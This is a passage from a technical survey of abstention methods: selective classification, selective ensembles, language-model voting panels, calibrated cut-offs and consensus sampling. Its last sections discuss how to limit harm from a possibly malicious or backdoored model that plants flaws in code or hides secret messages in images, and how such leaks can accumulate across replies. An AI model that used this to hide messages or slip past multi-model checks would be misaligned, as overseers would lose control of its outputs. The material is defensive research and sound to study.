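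The same quantity determines how many labels a learner can save by choosing which cases to investigate. If the bank has 1,000 unlabelled payments and a noise-free threshold, it can settle all of them with about ten investigations by always choosing the middle payment of the disputed range. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) generalises this approach to other classifiers. Its algorithm samples only from the region where the remaining candidates disagree, and the analysis uses θ to relate the size of that region to how far apart the candidates are.

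### When no hypothesis is perfect

The guarantees of the consistent selective strategy and of KWIK learning depend on the true rule being in the class. Suppose fraudsters keep their payments at scores between 0.6 and 0.8, so everything above 0.8 is legitimate. The two investigated payments look the same as before, so every threshold consistent with them still classifies a payment at 0.9 as fraudulent. Because the thresholds agree, the system blocks this legitimate payment.

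More experience may not correct this. A KWIK learner sees the correct output only when it abstains, and it never abstains at 0.9. It discovers that its class is wrong only if the outputs it sees rule out every hypothesis. Li and colleagues' limit on abstentions still applies when the class doesn't contain the true hypothesis, but the guarantee of accuracy does not, so the learner may abstain rarely and still be wrong. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the assumption that the class contains the true hypothesis "a major limitation" of the framework.

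Noise causes a different problem. If the bank's records contain a fraud at 0.2 and a legitimate payment at 0.9, no threshold fits them all and the version space is empty. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore keep hypotheses that are nearly the best. ILESS, Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version, works in four steps:

1. Find the hypothesis with the lowest error on the training data.
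2. Calculate a margin large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truly best hypothesis in the class has a training error within that margin of the lowest.
3. Keep every hypothesis within the margin.
4. Answer where all of them agree, and abstain elsewhere.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Wherever ILESS answers, it gives the same answer as the best hypothesis in the class, so it repeats that hypothesis's mistakes. In the example with fraud between 0.6 and 0.8, it would at best match the least bad threshold.

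The limit on abstention uses the error rate of the best hypothesis, R*, and the VC dimension d, a measure of how rich the class is (1 for thresholds):

abstention rate ≤ θ × R₀, where R₀ = 2R* + 11A/m + 6√(A × R*/m) and A = 4d ln(16em/(dδ))

Suppose the best threshold misclassifies 2% of payments, θ is 2 and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. With 100,000 examples, it is about 14%, and it never falls below 8% no matter how many more the bank collects.

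Some of that remainder is real, as an example from Gelbhart and El-Yaniv shows. There are only two hypotheses, one that flags the lowest 5% of scores and one that flags the highest 5%, and no case is actually positive. Each hypothesis is wrong on 5% of cases, so they tie for best. A rule that acts only when all the best hypotheses agree must therefore abstain on both ends of the range, or 10% of cases, however much data is available.

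ILESS is also difficult to run because the system can't check infinitely many hypotheses one by one. Instead, for each new case, it can look for the hypothesis with the lowest training error among those that give the case the opposite label. If that hypothesis falls outside the margin, all the kept hypotheses agree and the system can answer. This search is also hard for many hypothesis classes, so Wiener and El-Yaniv used an approximation.

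### Asking a demonstrator

An agent can act by itself only when its models agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that learns to imitate a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and hands over the decision when its models of the demonstrator differ. The agent's environment never restarts, so a mistake can have lasting effects. The demonstrator may act partly at random, in which case a single observation rarely rules out a model. The agent therefore assigns each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all models ranked above it.

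The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to decide. Suppose one leading model gives the demonstrator a 0.9 chance of approving a payment and a 0.1 chance of holding it, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The agent then has a 0.6 chance of approving, a 0.1 chance of holding, and a 0.3 chance of asking. It would never ask if the leading models agreed exactly.

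Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. A client quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching that client's tastes. There were 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, and the agent asked for help on roughly 4% of those.

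If the models include the true demonstrator, and α is well below the probability the agent first gave that model, it very probably stays among the leading models throughout. The agent then asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues also proved that events very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge, provided the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. This covers disasters the designers never listed, as long as the demonstrator would almost never have caused them.

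However, the formal bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. The limit on querying is proportional to 1/α³. With the α of 10⁻¹⁴ in the travel example, that limit is more than 10⁴², while the experiment had only 32,768 steps. Cohen and colleagues also accept that no computational model will match a real demonstrator exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but they did not prove it.

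### Choosing a treatment

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to choices between two actions, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. The past data show each patient's outcome only under the option they received. If the chance of receiving each option is known, as in a randomised trial, the method corrects for this by weighting. For example, a treated patient who had a 25% chance of treatment counts four times. The method then looks for a good policy within a fixed class, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions.

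The algorithm has two stages and uses half of the data in each. In the first, it finds the policy with the highest estimated value and collects the others that are nearly as good. For each of these near-best policies, it builds a new policy that follows the top policy where the two agree and abstains where they differ. In the second stage, it estimates the value of these abstaining policies on the other half of the data and picks the best. The final policy abstains where the top policy and one near-best policy disagree, which is less strict than ILESS, which abstains wherever any two of its near-best hypotheses disagree.

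When the policy abstains, its score is the average of the two options' outcomes plus a bonus p. Suppose a patient has a 58% chance of recovery with treatment and 52% without. A random choice gives 55%, so with a bonus of 0.05, abstaining scores 0.60, more than the better option's 0.58. In general, abstaining scores higher than the better option when the two options' outcomes differ by less than 2p. In the earlier payment example, guessing between two equally likely options cost 0.5 and abstaining cost 0.2, so the equivalent bonus is 0.3.

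Sawarni and colleagues measure regret, which is the value of the best policy in the class minus the value of the learned one. With the bonus and n past cases, regret is at most proportional to 1/(p × n), ignoring logarithms. Without the bonus, the limit is proportional to 1/√n, which is the best possible without further assumptions. A hundred times as much data cuts the limit by a factor of 100 with the bonus and by a factor of 10 without it. These results hold even if the ideal policy is not in the class.

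The comparison favours abstention, though, because only the learned policy can collect the bonus. The faster rate is meaningful only if the default is better than a coin toss by p. A doctor who reviews the case might well be that much better, but a default of no treatment might not. Sawarni and colleagues offer one other justification for the bonus. If outcomes may have shifted by up to some amount since the data were collected, committing to one option risks the whole shift, while choosing at random risks only half. Maximising value in the worst case is then equivalent to using a bonus of half the shift.

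In their simulations with a bonus of 0.05, abstaining policies usually had a higher value than ordinary ones, but that value included the bonus. A second set of simulations is more convincing because the default was an existing policy and no bonus counted towards the result. The system used the existing policy wherever the learned policy abstained, and adopted this combination only if it passed a statistical test on separate data. In more than 2,000 repetitions, it adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time, which was the intended limit. Testing the single best policy worked better with 500 cases or fewer, but from 1,000 cases upwards the abstaining method improved on the existing policy most often and by the largest margin. All the data were synthetic, and Sawarni and colleagues leave open how to run the algorithm efficiently on decision trees.

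### The cost of a richer class

Adding hypotheses can bring a missing true rule into the class, but each added hypothesis that fits the data can shrink the region of agreement and never enlarge it. In the bank example, with labels at 0.3 and 0.7 and scores spread evenly, the system answers on 60% of payments if the class contains only thresholds. If fraud can occupy any single band of scores, the system no longer makes the mistake at 0.9, because some consistent bands end before 0.9 and others include it. But it now abstains on nearly everything above 0.3, and coverage falls to 30%. If any set of scores could be fraudulent, the hypotheses agree only at 0.3 and 0.7 themselves, and coverage is practically zero.

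Large neural networks are close to that last case. With enough parameters, some network fits every training example and labels a new payment as fraud, while another fits them equally well and labels it legitimate. An ensemble of five trained networks will still agree on most payments, but five is a tiny sample of the networks that fit the data, so their agreement doesn't provide the guarantee of the consistent selective strategy.

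Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, makes the rule usable on neural networks by restricting the set of hypotheses. A fixed network turns each image into a point in space, and the hypotheses are the possible final layers that assign points to classes. Each must satisfy a Lipschitz limit, which caps how fast a class's lead over its strongest rival can change with distance. If "cat" leads by at least 2 at a labelled image and the lead can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, "cat" stays ahead at every point less than 0.5 away. The system answers when such limits leave only one possible class.

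In tests on two standard image collections, this rule answered a non-trivial share of cases after only a few labels. Khosravani states that the rule guarantees agreement among the permitted final layers, but that this agreement does not by itself make the answer correct. If the fixed network places a photograph of a dog right next to a labelled cat, every permitted final layer will classify the dog as a cat.

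## Votes, thresholds and how much disagreement to tolerate

If a bank screens payments with ten models, and nine would approve a payment but one would block it, a unanimity rule holds the payment. A more tolerant rule acts once a large enough majority agrees. The size of that majority depends on whether the bank wants assurance that retraining its models wouldn't reverse the decision or assurance that the decision is right. A vote may provide only one of these assurances.

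### Selective ensembles

A bank that retrains a network from a different random start may turn down a customer whom the old network accepted, although nothing about the customer has changed. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, try to prevent such reversals. They consider all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and define the mode prediction as the label that most of those networks would give. Nobody can train them all, so a selective ensemble estimates the mode from a sample:

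1. Train n networks, each from its own random start.
2. Count the votes for the two leading labels.
3. Calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur if every vote were a fair coin toss.
4. Give the leading label if the answer is 5% or less. Otherwise abstain.

Five networks can never pass this test, because even if they all agree, the probability of five fair coins all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. Six networks pass if they are unanimous, at 3.1%. Ten networks can pass with one dissenter, because the probability of a split of nine to one or more uneven is 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or 2.1%. They fail with two dissenters, because the probability rises to 10.9%.

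The table shows how many votes are needed when there are two labels, and the abstention rates Black and colleagues measured on two standard datasets. German Credit concerns credit risk, and Adult contains census records used to predict income.

| Networks | Votes needed | Abstained, German Credit | Abstained, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cannot pass | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 29.1% | 4.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 20.5% | 3.2% |
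| 20 | 15 | 16.5% | 2.4% |

The required majority falls from 90% with 10 networks to 75% with 20 and 61% with 100. A large ensemble can therefore pass the test even when nearly two in five of its networks disagree with the majority.

Selective ensembles gave more consistent answers than single networks. When Black and colleagues compared 24 single networks, at least two disagreed on 57% of the German Credit cases and 8.7% of the Adult cases. Removing one training example while keeping the random start fixed still produced disagreement on 26% of the German Credit cases. Among 24 selective ensembles of ten networks each, no two ever gave different labels to the same case.

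For any case, a newly trained ensemble is formally guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of giving a label other than the mode. That 5% is a share of all ensembles, including those that abstain. Suppose 51% of possible networks would approve a payment and 49% would block it. An ensemble of ten abstains about 98% of the time, but when it answers, it blocks the payment about 42% of the time.

The random start no longer determines whether a customer is approved or blocked, but it can still determine whether the customer has to wait. If 85% of possible networks agree on a payment, about 54% of ten-network ensembles will decide it and the rest will send it to an analyst.

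An arbitrary answer can still be right. On German Credit, an ordinary majority vote of ten networks was right on 74.6% of cases. The selective ensemble was right on 57.6% and abstained on 29.1%, so the majority vote would have been right on about 58% of the cases where the selective ensemble abstained. On Adult, the same calculation gives about 53%. The selective ensembles on Adult never contradicted one another, but about 14% of their answers were still wrong, compared with 16% for the ordinary vote.

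### Decisions that flip between equally good models

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models on different resamples of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. All 100 models predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on another, whose classification would therefore depend on which model a court happened to use. With random forests, the split was close to even for nearly a quarter of the test cases.

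Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models drawn at random agree on a case. If B models split into B₀ and B₁ votes,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency runs from about 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble abstains when self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, that means at least 87 must agree, whereas the test in a selective ensemble would accept 61. Cooper and colleagues argue that selective ensembles don't remove the kind of arbitrariness that concerns them, and these numbers support that argument. Adding models makes it clearer which label is in the majority without increasing how much the models agree.

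With random forests, the stricter rule would abstain on almost half of the COMPAS cases. But on Adult, it withheld cases where errors were more likely. The error rate was close to 40% among the cases it withheld and 8% among those it answered, compared with 17% for a single forest.

Abstaining also changed measured unfairness, which Cooper and colleagues define as the gap between two groups' error rates. A false negative is a positive case the system misses, and a false positive is a negative case it flags.

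| Data and error type | Groups | Average single model | With abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives | Women / men | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 6.3 → 4.1 points |
| New York mortgages, false negatives | Hispanic / non-Hispanic | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% | 0.7 → 1.1 points |
| COMPAS, false positives | Non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 2.1 → 3.0 points |

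Errors fell in every group, but the gap between groups narrowed only on Adult. It grew on COMPAS, though by less than the variation between repeated runs. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for arbitrariness, but abstention explains little of that. On COMPAS, the average gap was only about two points before any model abstained. Individual models had very different gaps, so a study that tests only a few can find large unfairness, or none, by chance.

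The rates after abstention also exclude everyone the system declined to classify. On Adult, it abstained considerably more often on men. Cooper and colleagues reply that uneven abstention is arguably better than less accurate and more arbitrary predictions for one group. That is reasonable if the people who take over those cases decide them well. They also tried a version in which every member is an ensemble. It abstained less often and more evenly on Adult, but its error rate on the cases it answered was 14%, and the gap was 5.8 points.

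### Panels of language models

The test in a selective ensemble is valid only if the members are random draws from one training procedure. Four language models from four developers do not meet this condition, and four votes are too few to pass the test even if unanimous. Panels of language models have therefore used other rules.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed two methods for deciding when to abstain in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. In the cooperative method, several reviewers comment on a model's answer, and a judge model uses their comments to decide whether to accept it. The reviewers can be other models or the same model prompted to act as an expert in different fields. In the competitive method, other models write passages supporting different answers. If a model has answered that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it might see one passage arguing for Sydney and another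 for Melbourne. It answers again after each passage, and the system abstains if the answer changes in most of these trials.

Feng and colleagues tested both methods on four tasks with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT, all long since overtaken by newer models. In 9 of the 12 combinations of task and model, one of the two methods was more accurate on the questions it answered than any of 11 existing methods. This measure favours systems that answer few questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the competitive method with ChatGPT was right on 94.7% of the questions it answered. A simple vote, which abstained when ChatGPT's repeated answers split too much, was right on 76.6%. But the published scores imply that the competitive method answered only about 34% of the questions, compared with about 80% for the simple vote. The competitive method withheld right answers to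 about 38% of all the questions.

Which rule is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the simple vote averages 0.42 points per question and the competitive method 0.31. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the competitive method averages 0.25 and the simple vote −0.14. The two score equally when a wrong answer loses about 1.7 points.

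Feng and colleagues also asked about elections held after the models' training data ended, so the only sound response was to abstain. The competitive method abstained most often. Across methods, the models tended to abstain less on elections in Africa and Asia and to assume an outcome instead. Researchers still use both methods for comparison, for example in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026).

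More recent panels have got good results from a plain vote. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve each problem once without seeing one another's work. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. When three matching votes were enough, it answered 94% of problems and was right on 98.5% of those.

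The additional answers were riskier than the overall accuracy of 98.5% suggests. Accepting three votes added answers to about 9% of the problems, and roughly nine in ten of those answers were right. Under Chow's rule, the panel should give them if the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%. If the penalty is 0.05, the threshold is 95% and the panel should require unanimity.

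A system can also respond to a split vote with more computation before it abstains. Liu ran two models on every problem and called the other two only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of running all four models, with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of 4. On 30 harder competition problems, the average was 3.2 because the first two models disagreed more often.

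The same cut-off can give very different accuracy on another subject. Unanimous panels were right on only 76.9% of graduate-level science questions and 70.2% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because the models share some mistakes. The error rate of even a unanimous vote is therefore unknown until someone checks it against known answers.

### Setting the cut-off from labelled cases

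Suppose a bank has 300 payments that its analysts have already investigated, and ten models vote on each. The bank wants at most 5% of its automatic decisions to be wrong. It could choose the loosest cut-off for agreement with an observed error rate under 5%, but a low rate on a few hundred cases may be luck, and trying several cut-offs makes a lucky result more likely. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports that a simple calibration of this kind on medical exam questions, with a target error rate of 10%, led to an error rate of 15.7% on new questions.

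A Clopper-Pearson bound allows for luck. If the system answered n labelled cases and got e of them wrong, the bound U is the error rate at which e or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ e) = δ

If the cut-off is fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds the bound U in at most a share δ of possible samples. With e errors in n answers, U is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters e + 1 and n − e. With no errors, this reduces to 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 0.1, U is 10.4% for 21 error-free answers and just under 10% for 22. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) points out that a system with fewer than 22 answered cases cannot be certified to meet a 10% limit at that δ, even if all its answers are correct.

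Testing several cut-offs requires a smaller δ for each. If the bank tests four and accepts a 10% chance that its limit fails, it can use a δ of 0.025 for each one. Four bounds that each fail at most 2.5% of the time have at most a 10% chance that any of them fails, so the limit holds whichever cut-off the bank picks. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves the general version, in which G candidate cut-offs each get δ/G. With invented counts, the bank's results might look like this:

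| Votes needed out of 10 | Payments answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| 9 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 240 | 10 | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 7 | 270 | 20 | 7.4% | 11.2% |

Three of the four cut-offs have an observed rate below 5%, but only unanimity has a bound below 5%, so the bank must abstain on 140 of the 300 payments. With ten times as many labelled payments in the same proportions, the bound for nine votes would fall to 3.3%, and the bank could answer at least two thirds of cases. Some of a calibrated system's abstentions are therefore due to a shortage of labelled data rather than the difficulty of the cases.

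The system can also pick a cut-off on half of the labelled data and test only that one on the other half, as *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* does. This avoids dividing δ but leaves fewer cases for the test. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) uses a δ of 0.10 for every candidate and keeps the passing cut-off with the highest coverage. Without a correction for the number of candidates, the chance that the chosen cut-off fails can exceed 10%. If no cut-off passes, that system abstains on everything.

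### A panel that checks Islamic citations

Language models sometimes misquote Qur'anic verses and Hadiths, the reported sayings and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad. In 2025, the IslamicEval shared task had research teams build systems to deal with such errors, and every system had to label every quoted passage. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, added the option to abstain.

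Rushdi and colleagues used a panel of seven members. Some were outputs that other teams had released, and the rest were new runs of models from different families. The panel scores each passage by how far the members depart from the majority label, and abstains when the score is too high. The researchers split the labelled passages 60/40 for calibration and chose the cut-off with a Clopper-Pearson bound, corrected for the number of cut-offs tested. The correction is small because, with seven votes, the number of dissenters can take only a few values.

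When the panel abstained on 14% of passages, its accuracy on the rest rose above the reference score from the public leaderboard. At 44% abstention (56% coverage), accuracy reached 94%, an observed selective risk of 6%. The calibration certified this region, but the guaranteed limit on risk is above 6%, because a Clopper-Pearson limit is always higher than the error rate in the sample behind it.

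Rushdi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with the leaderboard is loose. They measured accuracy on the development set because the labels for the public test set are unavailable. The leaderboard systems also had to label the hard passages that the panel could skip. However, the method needs no retraining and can use existing outputs.

A larger labelled sample let the medical system of Wang and colleagues certify many more answers. The system draws eight answers from one model, and all eight agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set based on medical exams. Since no vote could be stricter than that, the system ranked those questions by other evidence, including whether the reasons given for the eight answers supported one another. With a target error rate of 15%, it certified answers to 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. When Wang and colleagues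 enlarged the calibration set to 875 unanimous questions, the certified share rose to 89%, and the system could meet a previously unreachable 10% target for 22% of the unanimous questions.

### When the cases change

These bounds all assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose the bank's automatic decisions are wrong on 1% of domestic payments and 9% of foreign ones. If 90% of the automatically decided payments in the calibration sample were domestic, the overall error rate is 1.8%. If half of those decided in the holiday season are foreign, the rate rises to 5%, even though the models, the cut-off and the votes on any given payment would be the same as before.

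The 1.8% was also only an average. Customers who shop abroad had an error rate of 9% even while the overall limit held. Separate cut-offs for domestic and foreign payments would protect them, but each cut-off would need enough labelled cases of its own. Wang and colleagues calibrated each medical dataset separately for a similar reason. When they pooled two datasets whose unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% and 17.7% of the time, the procedure could not certify any coverage.

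A system becomes too cautious when it faces easier cases than those used to calibrate its cut-off. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), models abstained on nearly all the easy questions when the cut-off was calibrated on hard ones. When it was calibrated on easy questions, they answered every easy question with an error rate of 0.8%. The paper describes calibration on cases that are too easy as "useful but unsafe", but its experiment could not fully test that danger. The experiment used the same score for the cut-off and for sorting questions into easy and hard, so the system abstained on the hard ones almost automatically.

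Once the mix of cases has changed, the original calculation no longer gives any limit on the error rate. Wang and colleagues recommend recalibrating whenever the mix drifts. Recalibrating requires fresh labels, and a bank may wait weeks for customers to report fraud on the payments it approved. For payments it blocked, it may never find out whether they were legitimate unless someone investigates.

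## Consensus sampling for generated text and images

Voting relies on counting matching answers, but long outputs almost never match. Even if two models had an 80% chance of choosing the same word at every step, they would write the same 200-word letter less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. If a bank had ten models draft a letter to a customer, it would get ten different letters, and a system that required them to be unanimous would always abstain.

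One workaround is to compare meanings, as semantic entropy does. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), a language model reads all the candidate answers and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Oh and Lee (2025) tested this method with a small Llama model in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. The model's pick belonged to the true majority group 79% of the time, compared with 75% for a random pick. Oh and Lee's own method, which trains a few extra tokens to summarise each answer and then compares the summaries, reached 93%.

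Comparing the meanings of outputs doesn't help when the harmful part of an output leaves its apparent meaning unchanged. Two programs can do the same job even if one has a security hole, and two pictures of a horse can look equally innocent even if one hides a message. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that inspecting the output cannot reliably reveal some such harms. Their method compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output.

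### Comparing probabilities

A language model's probability of writing a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The model can also calculate this probability for a text that another model wrote. Suppose one model drafts a letter that it had a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ of writing. If a second model gives the letter a probability of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶⁰, it was almost as likely to write it, so releasing the letter adds little risk even if the first model is malicious. If the second model gives it 10⁻⁹⁰, the first model was 10³⁰ times as likely to write it. In a talk on the method, Kalai (2025) points out that people can't make this comparison, because nobody can state the probability that they would have drawn a given picture of a cat.

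The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which trains two models on separate data, so that each protected work is in only one model's training data. The combined system produces each output with a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, each model reproduces a different protected work half the time, but the combined system never reproduces either. Kalai and colleagues extend this to any number of models, allow for an attacker controlling some of them, and let the system abstain.

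### The algorithm

Consensus sampling takes k models, a number s of them that the designer assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. The system doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it draft an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that draft.
3. Release the draft with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
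4. If the draft fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose a bank's chatbot uses three models, on the assumption that two are safe, and can send reply A, B or C. Models 1 and 2 divide their probability between A and B, while model 3 puts most of its probability on C.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Chance of release per round |
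|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 75% | 30% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 67% | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

Each round has a 50% chance of releasing a reply. With a limit of five rounds, the system sends A about 58% of the time and B about 39% of the time, and it abstains the remaining 3%. It never sends C, even though model 3 gives C a probability of 0.9.

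### What the guarantee covers

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing an unsafe output over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing a program with a planted flaw. With s set to two, the risk over ten rounds is at most ten in a million, even if the third model plants a flaw every time. The result holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define the set in advance.

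In each round, the chance of releasing a particular output is the mean of its s smallest probabilities, as the last column of the table shows. That mean can't exceed the mean over any group of s models, including the s safest. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and R rounds proves the limit.

The guarantee is useful only for outputs that safe models almost never produce. If B were the unsafe reply, the two safest models would be 2 and 3, with an average risk of 0.2. With five rounds, the limit would be 100%, so the guarantee would rule out nothing. Kalai suggests that today's models might have a 5% chance of being tricked by a user into a harmful answer, and multiplying that by ten gives a limit of 50%, which offers little protection. A safe model should be far less likely to plant a flaw in code by accident, so the guarantee is more useful there.

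The same construction limits how much information an unsafe model can pass on through one reply. The system behaves as if the safe models wrote R drafts and the unsafe models could influence only which draft goes out, or whether any does. That leaves R + 1 possible outcomes, which can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With three rounds (R = 3), the limit is two bits.

### How often the system abstains

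If Z is the chance that one round releases something (0.5 in the example), the chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R.

Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. For models 1 and 2 it is 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9. If a majority of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s, whatever probabilities the other models assign. In this example Z is at least 0.9/2, or 0.45, so even if model 3 assigned all its probability to C, the system would abstain only about 5% of the time after five rounds. With an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining could be as high as 0.9^R, and the system might need 44 rounds to bring it below 1%. If s is 1, a single hostile model can force the system to abstain every time.

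Kalai and colleagues also prove that the algorithm's trade-off between risk and abstention is optimal in the worst case. With unlimited rounds, the example system would send A 60% of the time and B 40%, and its risk would be at most 1/Z (here, two) times the average risk of any two models. Suppose another rule also always answers but sends A 70% of the time. If A is the unsafe reply and models 1 and 3 are the safe ones, their average risk is 0.3, and the rule's risk is 0.7, about 2.3 times as high. Any other rule that always answers must send some reply more often than the algorithm does, so if that reply is unsafe, the rule's risk is more than twice the average for some pair of models. A bank that knew models 1 and 2 were safe could do better by ignoring model 3.

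### Two small experiments

The first experiment used random 64-bit strings. Two sources were harmless, and a third always included a secret 1 to 16 bits long. A harmless string matches a one-bit secret half the time, so consensus sampling had little to suppress. It suppressed longer secrets more strongly because harmless strings rarely match them by chance. More rounds reduced abstention, as the formula predicts.

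The second experiment used an open image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources generated ordinary images, and the third hid a made-up card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

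Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 12% from the data alone. More importantly, the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Z was therefore about 0.5, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are compatible with these rates, given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It doesn't show how often the method would abstain with separately built models.

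### When harmless models barely overlap

Small differences in style can leave two good models with almost no overlap in their long outputs. Suppose one model writes "cannot" 60% of the time and "can't" 40% of the time, another does the reverse, and they are otherwise identical. If each choice is independent, the overlap is 80% for a text with one occurrence, 53% for ten and about 4% for a hundred. If these two are the safe models in a panel of three, a text with a hundred occurrences could require more than 200 rounds to bring the chance of abstention below 1%.

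Kalai and colleagues see some reason for optimism because a good model tends to keep to whatever convention the text has already used. If both models chose a form once and kept to it, the overlap would remain 80% however long the text was.

Existing measurements are less encouraging. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate halves of a text collection and applied their rule one token at a time. For the larger pair, the limit on how far the combined model's probabilities could exceed a safe model's averaged 0.228 bits per token, a factor of about 1.17. Over 100 tokens, that compounds to a factor of about seven million. This may be tolerable for copyright, because a safe model's chance of reproducing a passage by accident shrinks even faster with length. But Kalai and colleagues take these experiments as evidence that even models trained in the same way can have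 very little overlap.

Working token by token has another weakness. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found that a fixed rule that ignores the text so far can let one model dominate, including a model that has memorised the passage. Their method gives less weight to whichever model has dominated so far. In tests on models trained to memorise their data, it cut the copying of protected text more than 25-fold. The method never abstains, and the property they prove concerns the balance between two models rather than a limit on the harm a hostile model can do.

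Overlap is easier to achieve when few outputs are acceptable, as with yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models give short hints to one small, trusted model that writes the text. They also describe a looser rule that multiplies the chance of acceptance by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 3, the system is up to eight times as likely to accept a draft, and the limit on risk is also eight times as high. All versions need the models' output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

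### Repeated questions and shared faults

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. If the safe models' risk is one in a billion, five rounds limit the risk to five in a billion per prompt, but over a million prompts that adds up to as much as 0.5%. Leaked information also accumulates across replies. Each card number in the image experiment took 67 bits, and five rounds allow up to 2.6 bits per reply, so the limit alone doesn't prevent a full card number from leaking over 26 replies.

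Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy the closely related copyright guarantee of Vyas and colleagues and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set word for word by asking enough questions. This holds however small the permitted leak per answer. Cohen constructed such models for the proof, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. It does show that a small limit on the leak per answer can still allow a large leak over a whole conversation.

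Consensus sampling also can't remove a fault that all the models share. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in one model gains little if enough others are safe, but Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts can trick many different models into harmful answers.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

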